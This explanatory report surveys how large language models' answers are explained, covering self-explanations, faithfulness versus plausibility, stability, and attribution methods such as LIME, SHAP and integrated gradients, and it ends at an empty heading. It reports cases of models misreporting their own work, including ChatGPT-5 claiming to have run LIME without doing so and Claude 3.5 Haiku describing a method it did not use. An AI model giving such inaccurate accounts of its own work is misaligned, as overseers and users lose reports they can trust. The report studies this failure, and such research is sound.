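# Explaining the outputs of large language models: the main techniques, their instability under small prompt changes, and the missing test of faithfulness

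## What it means to explain a language model's answer

Explainability is AI research that tries to describe a model's behaviour in terms people can understand. Many authors call it "interpretability". *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a model works overall, from local explanations, which account for one output on one input. A user who asks a chatbot why it gave a particular answer is asking for a local explanation.

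Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluent explanations of their own answers on request. Older text classifiers returned only a label, so researchers had to construct the explanation themselves. A language model's explanation may read well without describing how the model produced its answer.

In our running example, someone gives a model the review "The film was not bad" and asks whether its sentiment is positive or negative. The model answers "positive", and the person asks why.

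### From prompt to answer

Before the model processes text, software splits it into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, often with a space attached. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a 12-word German sentence that becomes 27 tokens. Capital letters can change where the software splits the text, so two strings that look nearly alike to a reader may reach the model as different sequences.

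The prompt is the text that the model receives. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator of the service. If the prompt also includes worked examples with their answers, it is called "few-shot"; otherwise it is "zero-shot". A new prompt changes the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes on its way to an output, but not the weights, which are the numbers set by training. An explanation of an answer should describe the model's internal computation, which consists of the activations and the operations on them.

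The network uses the prompt to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook example, the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. A model can also use these probabilities to classify reviews. Jurafsky and Martin give it an unfinished statement about the sentiment of a sentence, compare P("positive" | prompt) with P("negative" | prompt), and choose the label with the higher probability. Someone who asks why the model gave the film review its label is therefore asking why one probability was larger than the other.

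To produce longer text, the system picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text. Sampling, the more common method, draws the token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The system divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens. In the textbook's example, the top token's probability rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5, and to 0.95 at temperature 0.1. With sampling, a model can give two different explanations of the same answer to the same prompt.

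### Three families of technique

One family of techniques uses prompt design, which means wording the request so that the model gives an explanation with its answer. For the film review, the person might add "think step by step". The model would then write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the answer, such as '"bad" is a negative word, "not" reverses it, so the review is positive'. Prompts can also request other forms of explanation. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked models for a numerical score for each part of the input and for a counterfactual explanation, an altered version of the input that supposedly changes the answer. (Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing.) A counterfactual for the review would be "The film was bad", with the claim that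 the model would label it negative.

Attribution gives each part of the input a numerical score, meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output. Software outside the model usually calculates the scores, for instance by deleting words and recording how the output changes. The person who asked about the review would get back the five words with a number under each, high for "not", perhaps negative for "bad", and near zero for the rest. The scores come without a written explanation, so the reader has to infer that the answer depended mainly on the negation.

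A post hoc rationale is text that the model writes after it has given the answer. For example, after the model labels a film review "positive", a person asks "why?", and the model replies that "not bad" is a common understatement for a fairly good film. The model generates this reply by predicting more tokens, with the review, the label and the question now all in the prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) claims that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. That may be too strong, since the model works from the same review when it writes the rationale. But nothing in the procedure guarantees that the rationale draws on whatever produced the label.

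A chain of thought and a post hoc rationale are both self-explanations, meaning that the model itself writes them. Only the chain of thought can influence the answer, because its tokens enter the context before the answer, whereas the model writes the rationale afterward.

The literature uses "post hoc" in several incompatible ways. Herrewijnen and colleagues apply it to attribution, which they regard as the traditional post hoc approach. Teofili and colleagues contrast "post-hoc" methods with self-explanations, so they don't count a rationale written by the model as post hoc. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, a position paper, uses the term for both attribution and model-written rationales. In this report, "post hoc" refers only to rationales that the model writes after its answer, not to attribution methods.

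### Plausibility and faithfulness

The three replies about the film review all sound reasonable. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports what produced the answer. They give the example of a system with a separate text generator that learns from explanations people have written. The generator learns to write what people would write, but nothing in its training ties its sentences to the model whose decision it describes.

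Suppose the network labelled the review positive because short sentences containing the word "film" were mostly praise in its training data. The rationale about understatement would then be false, but it would read just as well. Models do sometimes give false explanations like this. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network behaved like a lookup table, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had reached the sum, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying, and didn't mention the lookup table.

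An explanation that helps people is not necessarily faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical tool that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the punctuation, and they would make better decisions. Yet every highlight would be a false claim about what the model relied on. Readers also cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not have needed the explanation.

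What would a faithful explanation have to contain? Hardly every multiplication in the network. Barez and colleagues ask for a correct causal abstraction of the internal computation, meaning a simplified account that keeps the important causes and the relations between them. They break this into four requirements:

1. Each step is causally relevant. If one can replace "'not' reverses it" with its opposite and the model still answers "positive", the step was idle.
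2. The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning, and some unstated factor is not doing the work.
3. The account is complete, in that it discloses all the critical causes.
4. The reasoning is sound by the ordinary standards of logic or of the relevant profession.

The last requirement is hard to reconcile with the others. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can reason wrongly. A faithful account of wrong reasoning will be unsound. Teofili and colleagues seem to have the better view. They measure faithfulness against the model's decision process, regardless of the true answer, so a faithful explanation of a mistake describes how the mistake arose.

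Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find inputs where the explanation doesn't match the computation. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This is sensible advice, but researchers still have no agreed test of faithfulness.

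### Stability

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone edits the prompt without changing its meaning. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) credits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) with one of the first formal measures of stability, based on the principle that similar inputs should get similar explanations.

Some papers use "stability" for a different quantity, the agreement between repeated runs on an unchanged input. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) defines it that way, and *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) in effect does the same. The 2026 study took 50 cases from each of four datasets of tabular records and ran several attribution methods 50 times on every case. LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular methods, both involve random sampling, so their scores can differ from run to run. On two of the datasets,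 however, SHAP's scores were identical across runs to the precision of the calculation. Run-to-run variation is best treated as background noise. An experimenter who rewords a prompt once and sees a new explanation does not yet know whether the rewording contributed to the change.

A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful. A model that answered every "why?" with "the overall tone of the review is favourable" would give perfectly stable explanations, but they would be worthless. SHAP's identical scores do not establish faithfulness either. Conti and colleagues attribute them to a large sample size. This means the calculation converges on a value, but the value may still not describe the classifier.

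*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) scores explanations by how similar the SHAP values are for pairs of similar inputs, and takes a high score to mean that the model reliably follows the same reasoning. That conclusion follows only if the SHAP values are faithful.

The opposite inference, that an unstable explanation is unfaithful, is easier to defend but still needs a premise. Jacovi and Goldberg state the premise that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If this holds, two different explanations of the same label for two nearly identical prompts cannot both be right. There is reason to doubt that it holds for language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change the output. If such a small edit can also change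 the internal computation, a faithful explanation should change with it, and an explanation that stayed the same would be suspect.

### Three sizes of prompt edit

How much an unstable explanation should worry us depends on how much the prompt changed. A trivial edit, such as adding a typo, a space or a separator, or dropping a full stop, is one a reader would not notice or care about. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the words, such as asking "Is this review favourable or unfavourable?" instead of "Is the sentiment positive or negative?", or replacing "was not" with "wasn't" in the review itself.

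The largest edit is a change of prompting strategy. Teofili and colleagues compared three strategies on the same records: a plain zero-shot request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request preceded by ten worked examples with sample explanations. Adding ten examples hardly preserves the prompt's meaning, because they show what a good explanation looks like, and a person who had read them would explain things differently too. If the reasons for "positive" change after the examples are added, the model may have followed the examples, whereas a change after a stray space means something is wrong with the model or the explanation.

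### Who needs the answer

A convincing text may be enough for a reader who is just curious about the film review, but other people have to act on what they read. A developer looking for a fault, for example, needs to know which part of the system to repair. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while the accompanying text reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the text will debug the wrong failure. A faithful account of the error would help them more, even if it were badly written.

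A doctor may spot bad reasoning that a lay reader would take for expertise. But a doctor can judge that the stated reasons are medically sound without knowing whether the model used them. The model may have relied on some accidental feature of the patient's scan and then produced textbook reasons. The danger grows when the answer is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even for incorrect predictions, and Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, warn that this leads to unsupported confidence. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the demand for friendly interfaces pushes developers towards plausible explanations, possibly at the expense of faithful ones.

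Some researchers also assume that a chain of thought is a true account of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and had a language model sort them by what they claimed. In 217 of them, a method or a safety argument depended on this assumption. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

An applicant who has been refused a bank loan wants to know what to change or whether to appeal. Suppose the explanation cites a low income, but the model responded to the postcode. The applicant finds a better-paid job, applies again and is refused again, without learning that the postcode mattered, which might have been grounds for a complaint.

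## Explanations the model writes when prompted

The simplest way to find out why a model labelled the film review positive is to ask it. This requires no special software or access to the network's weights, only extra tokens in the reply. The conclusions one can draw from the reply depend a good deal on the wording of the request and on whether the explanation comes before or after the answer.

### Ways of asking

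A zero-shot request about the film review might read:

> Is this review positive or negative? Give the label, then explain it in one sentence. Review: "The film was not bad."

Teofili and colleagues gave models a longer request of this kind for their record-matching task. They first explained what importance scores and counterfactual explanations are. They then asked for a single structured reply containing a yes-or-no decision, an importance score for each part of the two records, and a counterfactual, which was an altered pair of records that should reverse the decision.

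A chain-of-thought request asks for the reasoning first:

> Work through this review step by step, saying how each word affects the sentiment. Then write "positive" or "negative" on the last line. Review: "The film was not bad."

Many current models write step-by-step reasoning without being asked. OpenAI advises developers using its GPT-5 reasoning models to state the goal and constraints rather than prescribe every intermediate step.

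The few-shot version puts finished explanations in the prompt and leaves the last one for the model to complete:

> Review: "Hardly a triumph." Label: negative. Reason: "hardly" cancels "triumph".
>
> Review: "I have never been less bored." Label: positive. Reason: "never" and "less" reverse "bored".
>
> Review: "The film was not bad." Label:

The model continues the pattern, so the examples influence the length of its explanation and the kind of reason it gives. Both examples here explain a label by pointing to a word that reverses another word's meaning. If the model then writes that "not" reverses "bad", it may have found that reason in the review or copied it from the examples.

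In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compared sample explanations written by people, by the model under test and by a second model. They tested which samples improved the model's later answers, not whether the samples were true. When they attached explanations to the wrong examples, some of them from an unrelated dataset, the prompts lost only part of their benefit. An explanation can evidently be useful in a prompt without explaining the example it accompanies.

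### Forms of output

Most users get explanations in free text, often without asking for them. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asked ChatGPT only whether a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film was positive. ChatGPT classified the review and added that phrases such as "gorgeously elaborate" and "Middle-earth" suggested admiration. Such an explanation is easy to read but hard to test, because a reader can't tell from it what label ChatGPT would have given without those phrases. Researchers therefore often ask for narrower kinds of explanation.

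One kind of explanation is a list of words quoted from the input as evidence. Madsen and colleagues asked for the most important words "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". For our review, the list would presumably be "not" and "bad". *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a list "attribution" because it imitates the output of attribution methods, although the list contains no numbers.

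The model can also assign the numbers itself. Huang and colleagues told ChatGPT to score every word and punctuation mark from −1 for negative sentiment to 1 for positive, to three decimal places. They struggled to get a consistent format until they asked for a list in Python syntax. For the review "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", the model gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and zero to everything else.

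ChatGPT wrote these figures without measuring anything, though they look like measurements. The reviews averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.72 different scores per review when it scored the words before giving the label, and 5.69 when it gave the label first. The scores also didn't always follow the scale in the prompt. ChatGPT labelled one review negative, apparently because the film would be "a challenge" even for fans of Japanese animation, but it gave "challenge" a score of 0.4, on the positive side. The scores may have reflected a word's importance to either label. A reader who relied on the stated scale would wrongly conclude that "challenge" had counted towards a positive label.

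In a redaction explanation, the model copies the input and blanks out the words that mattered, as in "The film was [REDACTED] [REDACTED]". The claim is that no one could recover the sentiment from the remaining text. A model could satisfy this trivially by blanking out the entire review, though Madsen and colleagues did not see that happen. They preferred a visible marker to plain deletion because deletion can leave ungrammatical text of a kind that is rare in the model's training data.

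In a counterfactual explanation, the model changes words in the review instead of hiding them. Madsen and colleagues tried two wordings of the prompt, one naming the sentiment the edited review should have and one asking for the opposite of its current sentiment. Both asked for as few edits as possible. The reader must infer the reason from the edit. If the model deletes "not" from our review, it was presumably relying on that word.

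Models can also be asked for counterfactuals on problems whose answers aren't labels, such as arithmetic. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters a problem about a box of sweets. The box weighs 2 pounds, brownies triple the weight, jelly beans add 2 pounds and gummy worms double the total, so the answer is (2 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 16. The model answered correctly, and the researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed the starting weight to 3 pounds, which gives 22; 3.5 pounds would have given 25. When they gave the model its own revised problem, it answered 26. The revision was supposed to show what the model's answer depended on, but neither the correct answer to the revised problem nor the model's own answer was 25.

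When a model gives several forms of explanation at once, they can also appear to conflict. Teofili and colleagues checked whether the words that a counterfactual changed had the highest scores. When the models worked at the level of single words, on average no more than 5% of the changed words did. The two explanations need not contradict each other. In our review, "bad" might deserve the highest score because it is the only word with a strong sentiment of its own, while deleting "not" is still the shortest way to reverse the label. But with so little overlap, a user who saw only the scores would get a different idea of why the model made its decision than a user who saw only the counterfactual.

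### How the text arises, and why order matters

Whatever its form, the model generates an explanation token by token, like any other text. The network has no separate channel for explanations.

In the post hoc case, the model gives an answer *y* to the original prompt *x*. It is then given a follow-up question *q* and writes a rationale *r*, with tokens *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on.

1. The network computes P(*y* | *x*), and the system picks "positive".
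2. "Positive" and the question "why?" join the context.
3. The network computes P(*r*₁ | *x*, *y*, *q*), and the system picks the first token of the rationale.
4. Each later token depends on the earlier ones as well, so the probability of the whole rationale is the product of the terms P(*rᵢ* | *x*, *y*, *q*, *r*₁ … *rᵢ*₋₁).

The answer was already fixed at step 2, so the rationale cannot have caused it, and changing the rationale would not change the answer. The rationale may still describe the cause correctly, even though it came after the answer.

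However, the rationale depends on the answer, and a model can often write reasons for whichever answer the context contains. When the model got a question wrong, Dhaini and colleagues gave it the correct label and had it write a new step-by-step explanation for that label. This was a sensible way to produce corrective examples for later prompts, but the model was justifying an answer it had not given. A fluent rationale is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

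Because of step 4, once the rationale begins with "The word 'not'", the rest of the sentence has to be about "not". An early sampled token can therefore determine which reason the model gives.

With a chain of thought *c*, the model writes the explanation before the answer. It first generates *c* with probability P(*c* | *x*) and then answers according to P(*y* | *x*, *c*), so the explanation is one of the inputs to the answer. If the chain contains the sentence "'not' reverses 'bad'", that sentence can raise the probability of "positive".

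A chain must come before the answer to influence it, but coming first does not guarantee that it will. Suppose P("positive" | *x*, *c*) were 0.9 for every chain the model might write, including chains about the acting or the weather. The chain would then make no difference to the answer. This may happen in practice. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites evidence that a reasoning model's answer is sometimes fixed before the model has written much of its reasoning. Even a chain that does influence the answer may leave out other causes.

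Earlier text can influence a later answer. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had models solve problems that the models themselves had revised, both with and without the preceding conversation in the context. On the mathematics problems, the models reached the requested number much more often with the conversation, which contained that number, even though it should have been irrelevant to the calculation. Madsen and colleagues insist on checking a counterfactual in a fresh session because a model that has just read "make this review negative" may answer "negative" for that reason alone.

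The order of the explanation and the answer within a single reply also affects the explanation. Huang and colleagues compared prompting for word scores and then a label with prompting for the label first. In a favourable review of a portrait of "a conflicted soldier", the word "conflicted" scored −0.5 with the first prompt and 0.8 with the second. Because a model's output depends on both its weights and its context, Huang and colleagues regard the two prompts as producing, in effect, two different models rather than rival explanations of one decision.

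If a user asks a model to classify a review and gets "positive", then submits the review again with "think step by step" added, the resulting chain of thought belongs to the second answer. It may not explain the first, even if the labels agree. Asking for the answer and explanation together doesn't entirely avoid this problem, because the request for an explanation is in the context before the answer and can change it.

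### Eliciting an explanation and instructing the model how to compute one

Teofili and colleagues distinguish between eliciting an explanation and instructing the model how to produce one. An eliciting prompt specifies only the form of the explanation, as in "Score each word by how much it contributed to your answer." An instructing prompt also specifies the method, as in "Delete each word in turn, judge the review again, and report how far your confidence falls." They deliberately used only eliciting prompts because they wanted to know how reliable models' explanations are when no method is prescribed. Prescribing one would have measured how well the models follow a procedure.

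After each decision and its explanations, Teofili and colleagues asked the model to describe the procedure it had used to arrive at its scores, including the formulas. They collected 20 replies from each of three models, on records of fictional books and car parts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the same rule of thumb in all 20 replies. Fields on which the two records disagreed got positive scores and fields on which they agreed got negative ones, with larger numbers for the fields that usually distinguish one item from another. It added that it had not run the full LIME algorithm, which removes random sets of words, queries the model on each altered text and fits a weighted sum to the results. LIME needed an average of 183 altered texts per explanation when Huang and colleagues ran it on the original ChatGPT. ChatGPT-5 mostly wrote that it had run LIME, and quoted the formulas, but it had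 made no such queries. In several replies it described its scores as "illustrative placeholders". The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 named various methods, including word-embedding similarity and alphabetical distance.

Teofili and colleagues conclude that none of the models ran a formal attribution algorithm, which seems right. They also call this a root cause of unreliable self-explanations, but the evidence for that is thinner. Each description of a method is itself a post hoc rationale, conditioned on the scores already in the context. Claude's account was the most consistent of the three, but that doesn't make it true. A model might also conceivably give accurate scores without running a named algorithm. The clearest lesson is that technical detail made ChatGPT-5's account of something that never happened more convincing.

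Many prompts fall between eliciting and instructing. Madsen and colleagues' request for evidence words sets a condition that the list must meet but gives no method for meeting it. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used both a plain request for a counterfactual and a two-step version, in which the model first names the parts of the text behind its answer and then alters only those parts. Such extra guidance may not help. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), rationale-guided prompts made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. The edits were smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, but they were less likely to change the model's decision. The study suggests that the rationales may have reflected the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision process.

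### Access to its own states, or imitation of what people say

Madsen and colleagues give a reason to expect a model's explanation of its own answer to be true. Unlike a separate text generator, a model explaining itself uses the same weights that produced the answer, so it could in principle access or simulate its own behaviour.

The design of the network allows for this. Language models of this type are transformers, which compute each new token using intermediate values from earlier positions in the text. Some of the values that led to "positive" are therefore still available when the model starts its rationale. If training had taught the network to put those values into words, the rationale would be a report on its own processing. But the model may not use them, because it can write an acceptable sentence about "not bad" from the review and the label alone.

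The rival view is that the model writes what people usually say in such cases. Its training text contains many explanations of why a phrase is praise or blame, and a model trained to continue such text will produce convincing explanations whether or not they apply to its own computation. The human explanations it learns from may themselves be unreliable. Wang, writing about the use of language models to explain human decisions, cites psychological research suggesting that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In some experiments, people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly altered.

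Huang and colleagues interpret ChatGPT's frequent use of scores like 0.5 and 0.75 as imitation, since a person would pick those numbers. This evidence is suggestive at most, because a model with perfect access to its own states might still round its figures.

It is hard to decide between the two views on ordinary examples, because both predict that the model will mention "not". Madsen and colleagues similarly point out that if a model imitates people well enough both when it labels a text and when it explains the label, its explanations will agree with its behaviour without any knowledge of itself. They also varied their prompts, asking how either "you" or "a human" would classify the sentiment, because the difference might matter to a model able to represent its own behaviour. The wording had little effect on the classification accuracy of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. But this is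 weak evidence for either view, because both wordings should get the same answer on an easy review.

To distinguish access from imitation, we need cases where the model works in a way that people don't. If a model labelled our review positive because of the word "film", its explanation could cite that word if it had access to its own states, whereas imitation would produce an explanation about understatement. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in a way that people don't, but described the method children learn at school, which imitation explains better than access. One sum is too little to generalise from, however, and a model could have access to some of its states and rely on imitation for the rest.

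### What users of commercial reasoning models see

Several leading developers do not show their models' chains of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary, but the newer models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and provides a summary only if the developer requests one. Google returns "thought summaries" for its Gemini models.

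Other models make the chain of thought itself available. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a field in the reply that contains it, alongside the answer. OpenAI also publishes the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that host them should pass on the raw text.

At Anthropic, a different model summarizes the chain of thought, so the summary is not strictly a self-explanation. It is faithful only if it matches the chain and the chain matches the internal computation. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas, but a reader without the original chain cannot check this. The model that answers never receives the summary, so a sentence in the summary cannot have influenced the answer, even if a similar sentence in the chain did.

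Asking the model to set out its reasoning in the reply may not get around this. Anthropic warns that several of its recent models may refuse. If the model complies, it may still have reached its answer in hidden reasoning before it wrote the first visible word. A visible passage that begins "Step 1" and ends with "positive" looks like a chain of thought, but its steps would then be closer to a post hoc rationale, even though they come before the answer. The argument from order applies to the sequence in which the model generated the text, and with hidden reasoning the user sees only the end of that sequence.

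The same applies when a user later asks "why?". Anthropic's newer models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the context by default, while many older ones drop it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also keeps it by default, unlike its predecessors. DeepSeek's rule depends on whether the request offers the model external tools, such as a search function. If it offers none, the service ignores earlier reasoning, according to the Chinese version of DeepSeek's guide, *thinking mode*. So one model may write its rationale with its original reasoning still in the context, while another has only the review and the label and must come up with new reasons. The two replies may look the same to the user.

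## Attribution scores for parts of the prompt

Attribution methods base their scores on measurements, whereas the scores ChatGPT wrote for Huang and colleagues were part of its own account of itself. But the methods measure different things, so one can give a word a high score while another gives it zero.

The film review shows how this happens. Suppose someone deletes "not", "bad" or both from "The film was not bad", leaves the other words in place, and reads off the probability of "positive" each time. The numbers are invented:

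| Text | P("positive") |
|---|---|
| The film was | 0.5 |
| The film was not | 0.3 |
| The film was bad | 0.1 |
| The film was not bad | 0.7 |

### Occlusion

Occlusion deletes one part of the text at a time and records how far the output falls. If *f*(*x*) is the probability for the full text *x*, then

score(*i*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without word *i*)

Deleting "not" lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.6. Deleting "bad" lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3, so "bad" scores 0.4.

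Scores can also be negative. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. In a favourable review that told readers to "skip work to see it", the word "skip" scored −0.83, so the classifier did better without it. Scoring the correct label is a good way to find words that mislead a classifier, but explaining why a model chose a label requires scoring the label it chose, even if that label is wrong.

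Occlusion can miss important words when other words in the prompt give the same evidence. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting just one may not change the model's output because the other remains. Both words then score zero, although the label depends on them.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which runs the model on copies of the text with random sets of words removed and fits a weighted sum to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each word's coefficient in the sum is its score.

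The weighted sum is *g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φₙ*z*ₙ, where *z*ᵢ is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. LIME looks for the coefficients φ that minimise

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

Here π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) is the weight of a copy at distance *D* from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω limits the number of words in the explanation to keep it readable.

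The weights affect the scores considerably. If all four versions of our review count equally, the best fit gives "not" a score of 0.2 and "bad" a score of 0.0. If the weight halves with each deleted word, the scores become 0.33 and 0.13. If the version with both words missing gets almost no weight, they approach 0.6 and 0.4, the occlusion scores. The model is the same in each case, so the differences come from how the analyst defines a "nearby" text.

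The fit is also poor. With equal weights, the sum misses each of the four probabilities by 0.2, because no sum of separate contributions can represent "not" reversing "bad". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may be unfaithful where the model is strongly non-linear. They suggest using the altered copies to estimate how well the explanation fits, and showing that estimate to the user.

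LIME can still find real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one message listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation was useful because its implausibility exposed the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words. A model asked to justify the same label would probably have produced a theological reason.

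### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For text, the players are the words and the payoff *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the words in the set *S* are present. The score of word *i* among *n* words is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out word *i*, and |*S*| is the number of words in the set. This is equivalent to adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change when word *i* is added.

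Our example has only two orders. If "not" comes first, it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.3, a change of −0.2. If it comes after "bad", it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7, a change of +0.6. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of these changes, 0.2. For "bad" the two changes are −0.4 and +0.4, so its Shapley value is 0.0.

This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, lists them as efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the whole change in output. Symmetry means that words that play the same role get the same score. Linearity means that if two payoffs are added together, so are their scores. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to a word that never changes anything.

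The formula is expensive, since *n* words have 2ⁿ subsets. Twenty words already require more than a million. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets. It fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but drops the penalty Ω and gives a subset of *k* words the weight

π = (*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ]

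where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *n*. With ten words, a subset containing one word has 70 times the weight of a subset containing five. The full and empty texts have infinite weight, which forces the sum to match the model exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression over all subsets gives the Shapley values. LIME's weights are a rule of thumb and in general do not.

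### Why 0.6 and 0.2 are both correct

Occlusion and Shapley values compute different scores from the same four probabilities. On its own, "not" lowers the probability by 0.2 and "bad" lowers it by 0.4. If these effects added up, the two words together would lower it from 0.5 to −0.1, which is impossible for a probability. The actual probability is 0.7, so combining the words adds 0.8 to the sum of their separate effects.

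Shapley values split the 0.8 equally, so "not" gets −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 and "bad" gets −0.4 + 0.4 = 0.0. Occlusion assigns the entire 0.8 to each word, because deleting either one destroys the combination. "Not" then gets −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 and "bad" gets −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4. These scores sum to 1.0, although the two words together raise the probability by only 0.2.

Both calculations are correct, but occlusion shows which deletion would change the label, while Shapley values divide the rise from 0.5 to 0.7 between the words. Deleting "bad" would cut the probability from 0.7 to 0.3, but a reader who mistakes its Shapley value of zero for an occlusion score could wrongly conclude that the model ignored the word.

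### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input number changes slightly. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so software can calculate gradients with respect to those numbers.

The gradient at the input itself can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* would get no credit for an output that depends on it entirely. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline *x*′ and adds up the gradients along a straight line to the input *x*:

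IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

For text, the baseline is usually an all-zero embedding. A token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding, and the scores of all tokens add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

If the probability in our example varied as smoothly as possible between the four cases, integrated gradients would give 0.2 and 0.0, the same as the Shapley values. But the two methods can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the smaller of two numbers, as *x*₁ goes from 0 to 1 and *x*₂ from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line between the start and end points. Shapley values give each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result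 "somewhat subjective".

They also proved that the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetric inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs do not show that a path through intermediate embeddings, which correspond to no actual word, is a good way to probe a language model.

Some evidence suggests that it isn't. In an example from *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which proposes rival methods, integrated gradients put most of the score on the earliest tokens and obscured the decisive word "Columbia". Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found another problem in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can change abruptly along the path, and gradients don't capture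 the jump. With 200 steps along the path, the scores' total differed from the actual change in output by a median of 47% of that change. Holding the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the median to 17%. The rankings still did better than random ones at identifying tokens whose removal lowered the output, so a method can be useful even when it violates its own axiom.

### Attention weights

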